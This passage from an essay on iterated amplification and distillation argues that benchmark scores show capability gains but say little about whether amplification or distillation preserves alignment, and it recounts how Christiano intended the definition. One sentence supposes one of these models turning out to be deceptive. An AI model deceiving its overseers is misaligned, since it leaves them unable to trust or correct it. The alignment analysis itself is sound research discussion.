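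These results are about capability, but the shared name can make them look like evidence about alignment too. Christiano's argument needs amplification to make a system stronger and needs both amplification and distillation to preserve alignment. Benchmark scores help show whether amplification makes a system stronger and whether distillation retains skills. Like the results on the 2018 tasks, they provide almost no evidence about whether either step preserves alignment. Deep Cogito's description of IDA as an alignment strategy therefore depends on Christiano's argument, and its benchmarks don't show that its own procedures meet that argument's conditions. Similarly, if one of these models turned out to be deceptive, that would be little evidence against a version with a careful human overseer.

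Defining iterated amplification broadly also makes it harder to refute. If exact imitation proves too difficult, a defender can switch to approval. If people can't break up hard tasks, the defender can switch to recursive reward modelling, where people only have to break up the evaluation. Each move may be reasonable, but the defender then has to argue for the new version's safety from the beginning, because assurances specific to the earlier version no longer apply. For example, the claim that the ideal result is a tree of people applies only to imitation.

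Christiano meant the definition mainly as a tool for analysis. It narrowed down the ways people might train an aligned AI, and he says it made his research concrete much faster. He didn't mean to claim every method that fits the definition as his own, and he later called it naive to have expected readers to understand this without his taking more care. He hoped he hadn't made it too much harder for others to get credit for ideas that have the same form.
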